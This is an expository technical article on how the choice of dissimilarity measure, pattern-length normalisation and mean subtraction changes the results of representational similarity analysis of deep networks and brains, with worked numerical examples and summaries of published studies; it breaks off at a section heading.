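# Choosing a dissimilarity measure for the representational analysis of deep networks

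## Activation patterns, dissimilarity matrices and the main measures

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for describing how a neural network, or a region of a brain, responds to a set of inputs. A researcher presents the inputs, say fifty photographs, records the activity each one produces in a layer of the network, and calculates how dissimilar the activity is for every pair. The resulting table of dissimilarities describes that layer, and the researcher can compare it with the table from another layer, another network or a brain. Neuroscientists developed the method for brain scans and electrode recordings, and researchers who study deep networks later adopted it along with neuroscientists' habits, including their choice of dissimilarity formula. Different formulas can produce very different tables from the same activity.

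### From activations to points in a space

A deep network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit responds to a given input with a single number, its activation. The list of activations across all the units of one layer is the input's activation pattern in that layer. For n inputs and a layer of p units, the patterns form a matrix X with n rows and p columns. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one input, and each column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs. Neuroscientists use the same layout with different terms. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020), for example, uses "conditions" for the rows and "measurement channels" for the columns.

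Some layers' outputs must be reshaped or averaged to fit this format. A convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each of its filters. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* (2025) flattens each layer's output into one long list per image. Networks that process sound add a time axis, and *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (2023) averages each unit's activation over time.

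X has a geometric interpretation, which Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) set out for neurons in *Representational geometry*. Each unit is one axis of a p-dimensional space, and its activation is the coordinate along that axis. Each input is then a point in this space, and the n inputs form a cloud. We could draw the cloud for two units but not for two thousand, though the formulas for the distance between two points are the same in both cases.

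Two averages of X will come up often, and both are called "the mean" in the literature. The across-unit mean is the average of the entries in a row, which gives one number per input for the layer's overall activity on that input. The mean pattern is the average of all the rows, which gives one number per unit for that unit's average activity over all inputs.

### The two steps of RSA

RSA begins by turning X into a dissimilarity matrix (RDM, for "representational dissimilarity matrix"). In the notation of Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, the entry for inputs i and j is

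R(i, j) = d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two activation patterns and d is whatever measure the researcher has chosen. With an ordinary distance the matrix is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so it contains n(n − 1)/2 distinct values. Fifty photographs give 1,225. The word "dissimilarity" is deliberately broader than "distance". Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, prefer it because some measures that correct for noise can return negative values, which no true distance can.

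The researcher then builds a second matrix from another system's responses to the same inputs and measures how well the two matrices agree, usually by correlating the entries above their diagonals. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommended rank correlation, which compares only the order of the dissimilarities. Because a brain scanner may distort distances in a nonlinear way, a model can fairly be expected to predict only their order.

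RDMs let us compare layers without matching their units. If one layer has 512 units and another has 2,048, their activation patterns have different dimensions, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Even in two copies of the same network, unit 17 may not play the same role if the copies were trained from different random starting weights. An RDM has one row and one column per input, regardless of the number of units, so 50 inputs give a 50-by-50 matrix for both the 512-unit and the 2,048-unit layer.

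This problem led Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) to propose the method in *Representational similarity analysis*. They wanted to relate brain measurements, behaviour and computational models to one another, but nobody knew which unit of a model corresponded to which neuron or which part of a scan. They demonstrated RSA on human brain scans, comparing early visual cortex and the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, with models that ranged from simple to complex. Psychologists had already been comparing systems through their internal similarities since at least 1970, when Shepard and Chipman published on the subject, and Edelman and colleagues had applied the idea to brain scans in 1998.

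### What researchers conclude from a dissimilarity matrix

A single RDM can support the claim, for example, that a layer groups animals together. This claim holds if the dissimilarities between pairs of animals are small compared with those between an animal and, say, a tool. Comparing RDMs can support claims such as that one layer resembles another, or that a layer resembles a brain region more closely than the previous layer does.

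An early and influential study, *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008), compared how two monkeys and four people responded to the same 92 pictures of objects. The team recorded from 674 single neurons in the monkeys with electrodes. In the people, they used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and analysed 316 voxels, each about two millimetres across. They measured every dissimilarity between activation patterns as a correlation distance. In both species, the patterns in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, fell into an animate and an inanimate cluster, with faces and bodies forming subclusters among the animate objects. The monkey and human dissimilarity matrices also matched within categories.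 Early visual cortex in the human subjects had no such clusters. The team concluded that monkeys and people may share a common code for objects.

A claim that a layer groups animals together is more informative than a claim that the layer contains information about which inputs are animals. Researchers often test for such information by training a classifier, a simple program that tries to tell animals from tools using the activation patterns. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that a classifier can succeed on many different arrangements of these patterns. The animals might form a tight cluster, or they might lie in a long thin sheet just beside an equally long sheet of tools, so that many animals are nearer to some tool than to most other animals. The classifier succeeds in both cases, but the animals group together only in the first. Whether they group together depends on how nearness is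 defined.

### The main measures

*Measures of Neural Similarity* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2019) separates common measures that depend on the angle between two patterns, such as cosine and correlation distance, from those that depend on the size of the differences between them, such as Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how the units vary together. In the formulas below, x and y are two activation patterns with p entries each, and Σₖ is the sum over units k = 1 to p.

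**Euclidean distance** is the straight-line distance between two points:

d(x, y) = √[ Σₖ (xₖ − yₖ)² ]

In the Euclidean distance, every unit contributes its squared difference, so units whose activations vary most contribute most. Many papers use the squared distance and divide it by the number of channels, p, as Diedrichsen and colleagues do, so that a region does not get larger distances merely because it has more channels.

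**Cosine distance** is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two patterns, seen from the origin:

d(x, y) = 1 − Σₖ xₖyₖ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), with ‖x‖ = √(Σₖ xₖ²)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the pattern x, its Euclidean distance from the origin, where all units are zero. Two patterns that point in the same direction have distance 0 whatever their lengths, and patterns at right angles have distance 1.

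**Correlation distance** is one minus the Pearson correlation between the two patterns, taken across units:

d(x, y) = 1 − Σₖ (xₖ − x̄)(yₖ − ȳ) / (‖x − x̄‖ ‖y − ȳ‖)

where x̄ and ȳ are the across-unit means, subtracted from every entry of their own patterns. This is the cosine distance after that subtraction. It depends only on which units lie above and below the pattern's own average, and by how much relative to one another. The value is 0 for patterns that rise and fall together perfectly, 1 for uncorrelated patterns and 2 for exact opposites.

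**Mahalanobis distance** is the Euclidean distance after a change of scale:

d(x, y) = √[ (x − y) S⁻¹ (x − y)ᵀ ]

S is a p-by-p covariance matrix, usually of the noise, that describes how much each unit fluctuates and which units fluctuate together. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks differences along noisy directions and enlarges them along reliable ones. If all units have independent noise of variance 1, S is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the Euclidean distance. The cross-validated version, often called "crossnobis", combines two independent measurements so that noise does not inflate the result on average.

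**Centred kernel alignment** (CKA) compares two whole layers rather than two patterns. It centres each layer's matrix of pairwise similarities, then scores the agreement between the two matrices from 0 to 1.

### Four patterns, three answers

The measures can give conflicting results even for a layer of four units. Let A = (1, 2, 3, 4) be the response to some input. Let B = (2, 4, 6, 8), which is A doubled, C = (4, 3, 2, 1), which is A reversed, and D = (11, 12, 13, 14), which is A with 10 added to every unit.

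| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance | Correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5.48 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 4.47 | 0.333 | 2 |
| A and D | 20.00 | 0.054 | 0 |
| B and C | 8.37 | 0.333 | 2 |
| B and D | 15.17 | 0.054 | 0 |
| C and D | 20.49 | 0.127 | 2 |

By Euclidean distance, A's nearest neighbour is C. The differences between A and C are 3, 1, −1 and −3, whose squares add up to 20, giving a distance of 4.47. The differences between A and B are 1, 2, 3 and 4, whose squares add up to 30, giving a distance of 5.48. Correlation distance reverses the order, because the distance between A and B is 0 while A and C are as far apart as two patterns can be.

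Pattern D shows how correlation distance differs from cosine distance. Both are 0 between A and B, because doubling a pattern does not change its direction. Adding 10 to every unit turns the pattern towards the diagonal along which all units are equally active, so the cosine distance between A and D is 0.054. The correlation distance is 0, because it subtracts each pattern's mean across units, which removes the added 10. The Euclidean distance between A and D is 20, more than four times that between A and C.

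Mahalanobis distance also takes into account the noise in the units. Suppose units 1 and 4 have a noise variance of 9, units 2 and 3 have a noise variance of 1, and the noise is independent across units. We then divide each difference by its unit's standard deviation, which is 3 for the noisy units and 1 for the others. The distance from A to C falls to 2.00, because A and C differ mostly in the noisy units, while the distance from A to B falls only to 3.86. C was already closer to A than B was, and now it is closer by a wide margin.

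These disagreements carry over into the matrices. If we treat the Euclidean and correlation columns of the table as two RDMs, their six entries correlate at about −0.19. An analyst who saw only the matrices would have no reason to suspect that they came from the same layer. Whether B should count as the same as A depends on what a doubling of activity means in the layer. It may mean the same picture at higher contrast, or greater certainty about what the picture contains, which a later layer may well use.

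### How correlation distance became the default

The 2008 comparison of monkeys and people used correlation distance, which is one minus the Pearson correlation. The team cited as precedents a 2001 brain-scanning study by Haxby and colleagues and a 2007 study of monkey neurons by Kiani and colleagues. Five years later, Kriegeskorte and Kievit called the measure a popular choice because it complements traditional analysis of brain scans, which looks at whether a region becomes more active overall. Correlation distance ignores overall activity, so the traditional analysis would have missed whatever it detects.

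Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, gave a further reason for this habit long after it had formed. Each voxel pools the activity of tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons. Pooling averages away most of the fine differences between patterns but preserves the overall level of activity, which therefore makes up too large a share of the measured distances. Subtracting the across-voxel mean from each pattern corrects this. Under idealised conditions, in which each voxel draws its neurons at random, the correction recovers the true neural geometry exactly, on average. They think this subtraction explains why studies using correlation distance found such a close match between human voxels and monkey neurons. Correlation distance also scales every pattern to a standard size, which they regard as a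 drawback.

By then Pearson correlation had become routine. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues observe that neuroscientists usually assume it, and that the basis for choosing one measure over another is not always clear. Software reinforces the habit, as in BrainVoyager, a package for analysing brain scans that builds RDMs with correlation by default. Some neuroscientists have moved away from correlation, and *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) argues for the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance instead.

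The default spread to deep networks through studies that compare them with brains. Both the CORnet study and the study of audio models compute one minus the Pearson correlation for the voxels and for the units of each network layer. Using the same formula for both is a sensible precaution, but the default needs a separate justification for networks. The argument from pooling does not apply to them, because a researcher can read out every unit exactly. The argument from complementarity is also weaker, since few people study a network layer by asking how active it is overall.

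### What leaves each measure unchanged

We can compare measures by their invariances, the changes to the activations that leave a measure's value the same. In the teaching slides *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Hebart writes that Euclidean distance is invariant to baseline shifts and correlation distance to differences in scaling, and Lin gives a similar account. This summary is correct but easy to misread, because "scaling" and "shift" each cover several operations. Scaling can apply to a whole layer, a single pattern or a single unit, and a shift can add a constant to every unit of one pattern or add one fixed pattern to every input's pattern.

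The table below lists these separately. All scaling factors are positive. The entries for Mahalanobis distance apply when the researcher re-estimates the noise covariance after the change. Those for CKA are for its common linear form and apply when the change affects only one of the two layers. "Changes" means that the value generally changes, though it may stay the same for particular patterns.

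| Change to the activations | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation | Mahalanobis | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale the whole layer by one factor | all values scale alike | same | same | same | same |
| Rescale one pattern | changes | same | same | changes | changes |
| Add a constant to every unit of one pattern | changes | changes | same | changes | changes |
| Add the same pattern to every input | same | changes | changes | same | same |
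| Rotate the space | same | same | changes | same | same |
| Rescale single units | changes | changes | changes | same | changes |

The entry for Euclidean distance in the top row matters less than it may seem, because doubling all the distances preserves their order and ratios and doesn't change the correlation between two RDMs.

The rows also apply to steps that a researcher takes before computing any dissimilarity. In the study of audio models, the team first z-scored each unit by subtracting its mean over the sounds and dividing by its standard deviation. The subtraction adds the same pattern (the negative of the mean pattern) to every input's pattern, and the division rescales each unit separately. Either step can change the correlation distances. Two teams can therefore both report "one minus the Pearson correlation" for the same layer and inputs but get different matrices if only one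 of them z-scored the units.

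## Pattern magnitude: what is kept or lost by normalising length

In the four-unit example, B was A doubled, so the two patterns differ only in length, also called the norm or magnitude. Any pattern other than all zeros is its length multiplied by its direction, a pattern of length 1 that shows how the activity is divided among the units. Cosine and correlation distance discard the length. Whether this matters depends on why some inputs produce longer patterns than others, which varies between networks.

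### Length and direction in a Euclidean distance

If θ is the angle between patterns x and y, their squared Euclidean distance splits into two terms:

‖x − y‖² = (‖x‖ − ‖y‖)² + 2‖x‖‖y‖(1 − cos θ)

The first term depends only on the difference between the two lengths and is zero when they are equal. The second is the cosine distance multiplied by twice the product of the lengths, so the same angle counts for more between two strong patterns than between two weak ones.

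In the example, the squared distance between A and B is 30, all from the first term, because the two patterns point the same way. The squared distance between A and C is 20, all from the second term, because reversing a pattern keeps its length. Although both are Euclidean distances, the 5.48 between A and B reflects only a difference in length, and the 4.47 between A and C only a difference in direction.

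Correlation distance is also a Eucli­dean distance, taken after two changes to the patterns. First subtract each pattern's across-unit mean, then divide the result by its own length:

x̃ = (x − x̄) / ‖x − x̄‖ and ỹ = (y − ȳ) / ‖y − ȳ‖

Both new patterns have length 1, and the sum of the products of their entries is the Pearson correlation r. Expanding the square gives

‖x̃ − ỹ‖² = ‖x̃‖² + ‖ỹ‖² − 2 Σₖ x̃ₖỹₖ = 1 + 1 − 2r = 2(1 − r)

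The squared Euclidean distance between the normalised patterns is twice the correlation distance. A and C are exact opposites once we subtract their means, so their correlation is −1 and their normalised patterns lie 2 apart, which gives 2² = 4 = 2(1 − (−1)). If we divide by length without subtracting the mean, the squared distance is 2(1 − cos θ), twice the cosine distance.

The factor of 2 disappears when a researcher correlates two matrices, so an RDM of correlation distances and an RDM of squared Euclidean distances between normalised patterns are interchangeable. The unsquared distances keep the same order but not the same spacing. Choosing correlation distance over squared Euclidean distance therefore means subtracting the across-unit mean and equalising the lengths, two preprocessing steps that a researcher can also choose separately.

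### Scaling a layer and scaling an input

Rescaling a whole layer leaves the correlation between RDMs unchanged, so a difference in overall activity between two layers, or between a network and a brain, is no reason to normalise individual patterns. However, differences in pattern length between inputs can affect the correlation.

Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to cats and another that responds to trucks. A clear photograph of a cat produces the pattern (10, 0) and a faint one produces (1, 0). For trucks, the corresponding patterns are (0, 10) and (0, 1).

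| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cat and faint cat | 9.00 | 0 |
| Clear truck and faint truck | 9.00 | 0 |
| Clear cat and clear truck | 14.14 | 1 |
| Clear cat and faint truck | 10.05 | 1 |
| Faint cat and clear truck | 10.05 | 1 |
| Faint cat and faint truck | 1.41 | 1 |

Cosine distance groups the photographs by animal and vehicle. The closest pair by Euclidean distance is the faint cat and the faint truck, and the two columns are almost uncorrelated (−0.01). The cosine column is more useful for judging whether the layer separates cats from trucks, but it doesn't show which photographs the layer barely responds to.

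If all patterns had the same length L, the first term of the formula would vanish and the squared Euclidean distance would be 2L² times the cosine distance, so the two measures would differ only in scale. How much they differ in practice depends on how much the lengths vary, which Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured in seven language models in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They took the activation pattern at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each prompt, three quarters of the way through the network. In the six Llama and Qwen models, the standard deviation of the lengths was between 6% and 9% of their mean. In Gemma-2-9B it was 53%, which they attribute to where that architecture places its normalisation.

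If length and direction vary independently and the average cosine distance is 0.5, a spread of 8% in length accounts for about 1% of the average squared Euclidean distance, and a spread of 53% accounts for about 36%. The share is larger when all the patterns point in roughly the same direction. With an average cosine distance of 0.05, a spread of 8% accounts for about 11%.

The choice of tokens matters at least as much as the choice of model. When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled all prompt tokens, the spread in pattern length rose to between 100% and 479%, largely because typical lengths differ between positions. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token often has a disproportionately long pattern. A Euclidean RDM built from these pooled tokens would mostly reflect each token's position in the prompt.

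### Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

The best-known demonstration of how normalising affects a conclusion about deep networks comes from *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020). Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a nine-layer convolutional network, to classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories. The copies saw the same images in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Their final accuracies ranged from 84.4% to 85.9%.

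The team showed each copy 1,000 test images, 100 from each category, and built an RDM with 499,500 distinct dissimilarities for every layer. For each of the 45 pairs of networks, they calculated the squared Pearson correlation between the two networks' matrices, which is the share of variance the matrices have in common. They repeated the analysis on the average pattern for each category, which reduces each matrix to 45 dissimilarities. The average agreement in the last layer was as follows.

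| What the matrix compares | Correlation distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 single images | 44% | 74% |
| 10 category averages | 88% | 95% |

Two networks that differ only in their seed share less than half of the variance in their dissimilarities when measured by correlation distance, but almost three quarters when measured by Euclidean distance. The 95% confidence intervals (43–46% and 73–75%) are far apart, so the gap comes from the measures rather than the sample of networks. The gap is much smaller for the category averages, and both measures then support the conclusion that the networks arrange the ten categories similarly. Averaging many images does not by itself produce such high agreement, since averaging randomly chosen groups of images gave a 95% interval of 14% to 81%.

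Mehrer and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance gives higher agreement partly because it is sensitive to overall activation, which may overshadow finer differences between patterns. Correlation distance removes both the across-unit mean and the length, so comparing it with Euclidean distance doesn't isolate the effect of length. They therefore computed Euclidean distances between patterns scaled to unit length, without subtracting the mean. Agreement was lower than for ordinary Euclidean distance, which supports their explanation because only the lengths had changed.

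A further variant used only the absolute difference between two patterns' lengths, which is squared in the first term of the formula above. Agreement on this measure also declined with depth, so the deeper layers of the networks differ in how strongly they respond to particular images as well as in direction. The shared part of length may hide the comparison of interest, as the word "overshadow" implies, but it could equally be a real similarity between the networks, for instance if they all respond strongly to the images that are easy to classify. The experiment does not distinguish these possibilities.

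Agreement fell considerably from the early layers to the late ones under every measure (correlation, cosine, both kinds of Euclidean distance, and differences in length alone). It also fell in a second, seven-layer architecture, to 71% by correlation distance. Agreement between ten copies of AlexNet, a larger network trained on the ImageNet photographs, fell too, though not steadily. By correlation distance, it was lowest in the first fully connected layer, at 62%, and was 84% in the penultimate layer.

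The team traced most of the disagreement to single images within a category. When they restricted the matrices to pairs from the same category, agreement fell with depth about as steeply as in the full matrices. Layers that separated the categories better also agreed less across networks (r = −0.92), probably because the training task requires a network to separate cats from trucks but not to arrange the cats in any particular way relative to one another. Other factors had smaller effects. Removing the mean pattern slightly raised agreement for correlation and cosine distance, and training with dropout, which silences random units, also raised it.

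Mehrer (2019), in *Computational models of the human visual cortex*, reports that changing the seed altered the correlation-distance matrices about as much as replacing every training image with another from the same category. A researcher who studies a single trained network should therefore expect some of its late-layer geometry to be specific to that copy, though the choice of measure affects how much.

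### Weak patterns that look far apart

The main argument against normalising length is that it can make two inputs to which a layer hardly responds appear as different as two inputs to which it responds strongly. Suppose two inputs produce the patterns (10, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0, 0), and two others produce (0.1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0, 0). The correlation distance is 1.33 for both pairs. The Euclidean distance is 14.14 for the strong pair and 0.14 for the weak one.

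If every unit also had independent noise with a variance of 1, as a brain recording might, the best possible classifier would tell the strong patterns apart almost without error but would get the weak ones right only about 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The weak patterns would be almost entirely noise, so measured correlations between them would be around zero and the correlation distance would be close to 1. An analyst would conclude that the two responses were unrelated, when there was hardly any response to compare. Correlation distance therefore need not track how easily a classifier, or a later stage of processing, can tell two inputs apart.

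The objection is strongest for brain data. A trained network usually gives the same activations each time it sees the same input, so a researcher can distinguish (0.1, 0, 0, 0) from (0, 0.1, 0, 0). Whether the next layer can use so small a difference depends on how it processes its input. If it only multiplies its input by fixed weights, a difference a hundred times smaller has an effect a hundred times smaller. If it first rescales its input to a standard length, the weak pair becomes as distinct as a strong pair with the same directions.

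Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make a similar point about the brain. They argue that Pearson correlation should describe a region well if the region normalises its input patterns, whereas Euclidean distance should do better if the region compares them with a rigid template. Which operation a brain region performs has to be tested, but we can look up the next operation in a network.

Many networks use rectified linear units, which set negative values to zero, so an input can leave every unit of a small layer at zero. Such a pattern has no direction, and cosine and correlation distance are undefined for it because their formulas would divide by zero. Euclidean distance is still defined.

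### What the length of a pattern reflects

The argument for normalising is that a pattern's length may have little to do with what the input contains. Contrast is the simplest example. In a network with only weights and rectified linear units, and no bias terms, halving every pixel value halves every activation in every layer. A faint image of a cat then produces a pattern with the same direction as the clear image's, but half the length. Most networks have bias terms, so this holds only approximately for them.

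Length can also reflect how familiar an input is. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied SimCLR and SimSiam, two methods that train image networks without labels. Both methods compare output patterns by cosine similarity alone, which ignores length, but the team proved that training still affects length. The training signal always pushes an output pattern at right angles to itself, which makes the pattern longer, just as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than either of the other sides. Patterns in regions that receive many updates should therefore grow most. In a simulation with classes of unequal size, the frequent classes ended up with longer patterns.

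Real networks showed the same relation. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 produced slightly shorter patterns for unseen CIFAR-10 images than for training images, and much shorter ones for images from a different dataset, CIFAR-100. Nearest-neighbour classification was more accurate for images with longer patterns, and the roughly 50 people who had labelled each test image agreed more closely on them. Draganov and colleagues interpret length as the network's confidence. Cosine distance would remove this information, which is probably a distraction in a study of which images a network groups together but may be the main interest in a study of how networks represent ambiguous images. Mehrer and colleagues mention a similar case in the brain, a 2019 study by Jaegle and colleagues in which the overall size of the response in inferior temporal cortex predicted how memorable an image was.

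In language models, length can depend on how common a word is, but less uniformly. Each model has a table of embeddings, the starting patterns it assigns to tokens. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which frequent tokens had shorter embeddings than rare ones. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that, early in OLMo-1B's training, more frequent tokens had longer output embeddings up to about 10,000 occurrences, but the most common tokens had shorter ones. The model's separate input embeddings had barely changed from their initial lengths. Researchers therefore need to check whether length reflects word frequency in a given model, and in which direction. These results concern the embedding tables, and later layers may differ.

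Aparin and Gaintseva tested more directly whether length carries content in later layers. They trained linear classifiers to predict truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from language models' activation patterns. Classifiers given patterns scaled to unit length did almost as well as those given the originals, while classifiers given only the lengths stayed near chance. This held even in Gemma, where lengths vary widely. Using cosine distance therefore loses very little information about these concepts.

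The models still use length. Aparin and Gaintseva turned patterns strongly towards a concept to change a model's behaviour. Making the patterns 20% longer as well reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. It had little effect on the intended behaviour, changing it by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) tested how the language model Pythia-410M uses the length and direction of its patterns. They changed one or the other in eight middle layers, matching the changes so that each moved a pattern by the same Euclidean distance. Small changes of direction raised the model's prediction error up to 43 times as much as changes of length. But changes of length did more harm when the model had to choose between sentences such as "the dogs run"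 and "the dogs runs". Moving patterns by a distance of 5, when their typical lengths were 15 to 25, reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1% for changes of length but only to 87.9% for changes of direction.

Displacements of equal Euclidean length thus had very unequal effects, and which kind of displacement did more harm depended on the task. This is a reason not to treat length as noise. However, the result does not show that length normally differs between singular and plural sentences, and an RDM can only pick up differences that the inputs produce.

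Two vision networks with nearly the same accuracy can also differ in where they encode information about an image's category. Yu and Park (2026), in *Norm or Direction?*, compared VMamba and MambaOut, which classify standard ImageNet photographs with 81.3% and 81.5% accuracy. Both divide an image into spatial tokens, each with its own activation pattern. In MambaOut the longest patterns were on the main object, but in VMamba they were often in the background.

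Yu and Park then scaled every token to unit length and used each network's own classifier to identify the image from one token at a time. Average accuracy was 52.5% for VMamba and 31.5% for MambaOut. When the task was to label every region of an image, unit-length tokens lowered VMamba's score only from 47.9 to 47.5, but MambaOut's from 47.1 to 41.5. Some of the loss could come from the unfamiliar scale, since a classifier trained on tokens of natural length may misclassify rescaled ones. Even so, the difference between the networks makes it hard to argue that length is generally irrelevant to content in vision.

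This case also shows that "normalising length" is ambiguous when an input has many tokens. A researcher who joins all the tokens of an image into one pattern and computes cosine distances removes differences in total length between images but keeps the relative lengths of the tokens within each image, so long tokens still dominate the result. Scaling each token to the same length first, as Yu and Park did, also removes those relative lengths and gives a different matrix.

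### Layers that normalise their own input

Most language models contain layers that do some of this normalising themselves. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) describes the older type, LayerNorm, as two steps: centring, which subtracts the across-unit mean, and scaling, which brings the average squared activation to 1. RMSNorm keeps only the scaling. Before any learned adjustments, and ignoring the tiny constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero, a layer of p units therefore has these outputs:

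LayerNorm(x) = √p (x − x̄) / ‖x − x̄‖ and RMSNorm(x) = √p x / ‖x‖

LayerNorm and RMSNorm are the two normalisations from the start of the section, multiplied by √p. After LayerNorm, the squared Euclidean distance between two patterns is 2p(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the original patterns, so Euclidean, cosine and correlation distance give the same ranking of input pairs. After RMSNorm, the squared Euclidean distance is 2p(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the original patterns, so Euclidean and cosine distance give the same ranking.

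In practice the agreement is only approximate, because both types usually multiply each unit by a learned gain, and LayerNorm may also add a learned constant. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the outputs then lie on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, so their lengths are constrained but not equal. If some gains are much larger than others, Euclidean and cosine distance can differ again.

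It matters whether a researcher records activations before or after normalisation. In many language models, each block of layers reads a normalised copy of a running pattern and adds its output to the unnormalised original. A Euclidean RDM of the running pattern therefore includes differences in length that the next block removes from its input. Those differences still affect later patterns, because the same addition turns a longer pattern less. Adding a pattern of length 1 at right angles turns a running pattern of length 10 by 5.7 degrees, but one of length 20 by only 2.9 degrees.

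This may partly explain why changes of length harmed prediction in Pythia, which uses LayerNorm. Vardhan and Teja restored the LayerNorm outputs to their original values and recovered about 30% of the damage from changes of length, compared with 14% of the damage from changes of direction. They found a different pattern in models with RMSNorm, so their results do not apply to every language model.

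Normalising length does not necessarily remove the effects of variables correlated with it. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found that rarer tokens had embeddings with higher variance across units (a rank correlation of −0.63 between variance and token count). This variance is the squared length after centring, divided by the number of units. LayerNorm equalised the lengths, yet the token counts were still recoverable from its output. Switching to correlation distance may therefore fail to remove the effect of word frequency from an RDM, because frequency may also affect the directions of the vectors.

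LayerNorm subtracts the across-unit mean from each pattern, but RMSNorm does not. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) describes LayerNorm's centring as confining patterns to a flat subspace in which the activations sum to zero, and RMSNorm as projecting them onto a sphere. Patterns on that sphere can still have different across-unit means, so cosine and correlation distance can disagree after RMSNorm even though every pattern has the same length.

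## Mean offsets: two different averages that can be subtracted

LayerNorm and correlation distance both subtract the across-unit mean, which is one number per input. Researchers also often subtract the mean pattern, which is each unit's average across inputs, from every input's pattern. Neuroscientists call this "cocktail-blank normalisation". Papers describe both steps as "centring" or "removing the mean", but they have different effects. Subtracting the across-unit mean changes Euclidean distance but not correlation distance, while subtracting the mean pattern changes correlation distance but not Euclidean distance.

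Suppose a layer of two units responds to two inputs with the patterns (1, 3) and (5, 7). Subtracting each pattern's mean across units, 2 and 6, turns both patterns into (−1, 1), so they become identical. Subtracting the mean pattern across inputs, (3, 5), instead gives (−2, −2) and (2, 2), which are exact opposites.

Subtracting the across-unit mean from the activation matrix X makes every row sum to zero, and subtracting the mean pattern makes every column sum to zero. Doing both gives the same matrix in either order, unless the researcher scales each pattern to unit length in between.

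The across-unit mean contributes its own term to the squared Euclidean distance between two patterns of p units:

‖x − y‖² = p(x̄ − ȳ)² + ‖(x − x̄) − (y − ȳ)‖²

Subtracting the across-unit mean removes the first term. In the four-unit example, D was A with 10 added to every unit, so their squared distance falls from 400 to 0. The squared distance between A and its double B falls from 30 to 5. Subtracting this mean generally changes Mahalanobis distance and CKA too. It turns cosine distance into correlation distance and leaves correlation distance unchanged.

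Subtracting the mean pattern from both x and y leaves x − y unchanged. Of the measures in the opening section's table of invariances, only cosine and correlation distance generally change. Correlation distance stays the same if the mean pattern has the same value in every unit, because it already removes any constant added to all units.

### Moving the origin

Cosine and correlation distance depend on the directions of two patterns from the origin, and subtracting the mean pattern moves the origin to the center of the patterns. Let a = (1, −1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 0, 1, −1). These patterns involve different units and are uncorrelated, so their correlation distance is 1. If the layer adds (10, −10, 0, 0) to its response to every input, the patterns become (11, −11, 0, 0) and (10, −10, 1, −1), which point in almost the same direction. The table also shows the effect of subtracting two different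 mean patterns.

| Change to a and b | Euclidean distance | Correlation distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Add (10, −10, 0, 0) to both | 2 | 0.005 |
| Subtract the mean of a and b | 2 | 2 |
| Subtract the mean of a, b and a third input, (6, −6, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.13 |

Correlation distance subtracts each pattern's mean across units, but that mean is zero for all these patterns, so the offset remains. Subtracting the mean pattern across inputs removes the offset, but doesn't return the distance to 1. With only two inputs, the patterns become exact opposites after this subtraction, so the distance between them is 2. Including one strong third input lowers the distance between the first two to 0.13, although the layer's responses to them haven't changed.

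A correlation distance computed after this subtraction therefore depends on the whole set of inputs. Consider a layer in which animals and tools form two clouds of the same shape, with centres 2 apart. Within each cloud, the images scatter in many directions, at a mean squared distance of 1 from their centre. If the researcher shows equal numbers of both, the subtraction moves the origin to the point halfway between the centres, and the average cosine distance within either category is about 0.5. With nine animals for every tool, the origin moves close to the centre of the animals, and the average distance is about 0.96 between two animals and 0.24 between two tools. A researcher might then report that the layer groups tools much more tightly than animals, although the clouds have the same shape and only the number of images differs.

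### What happens to a conclusion about coding

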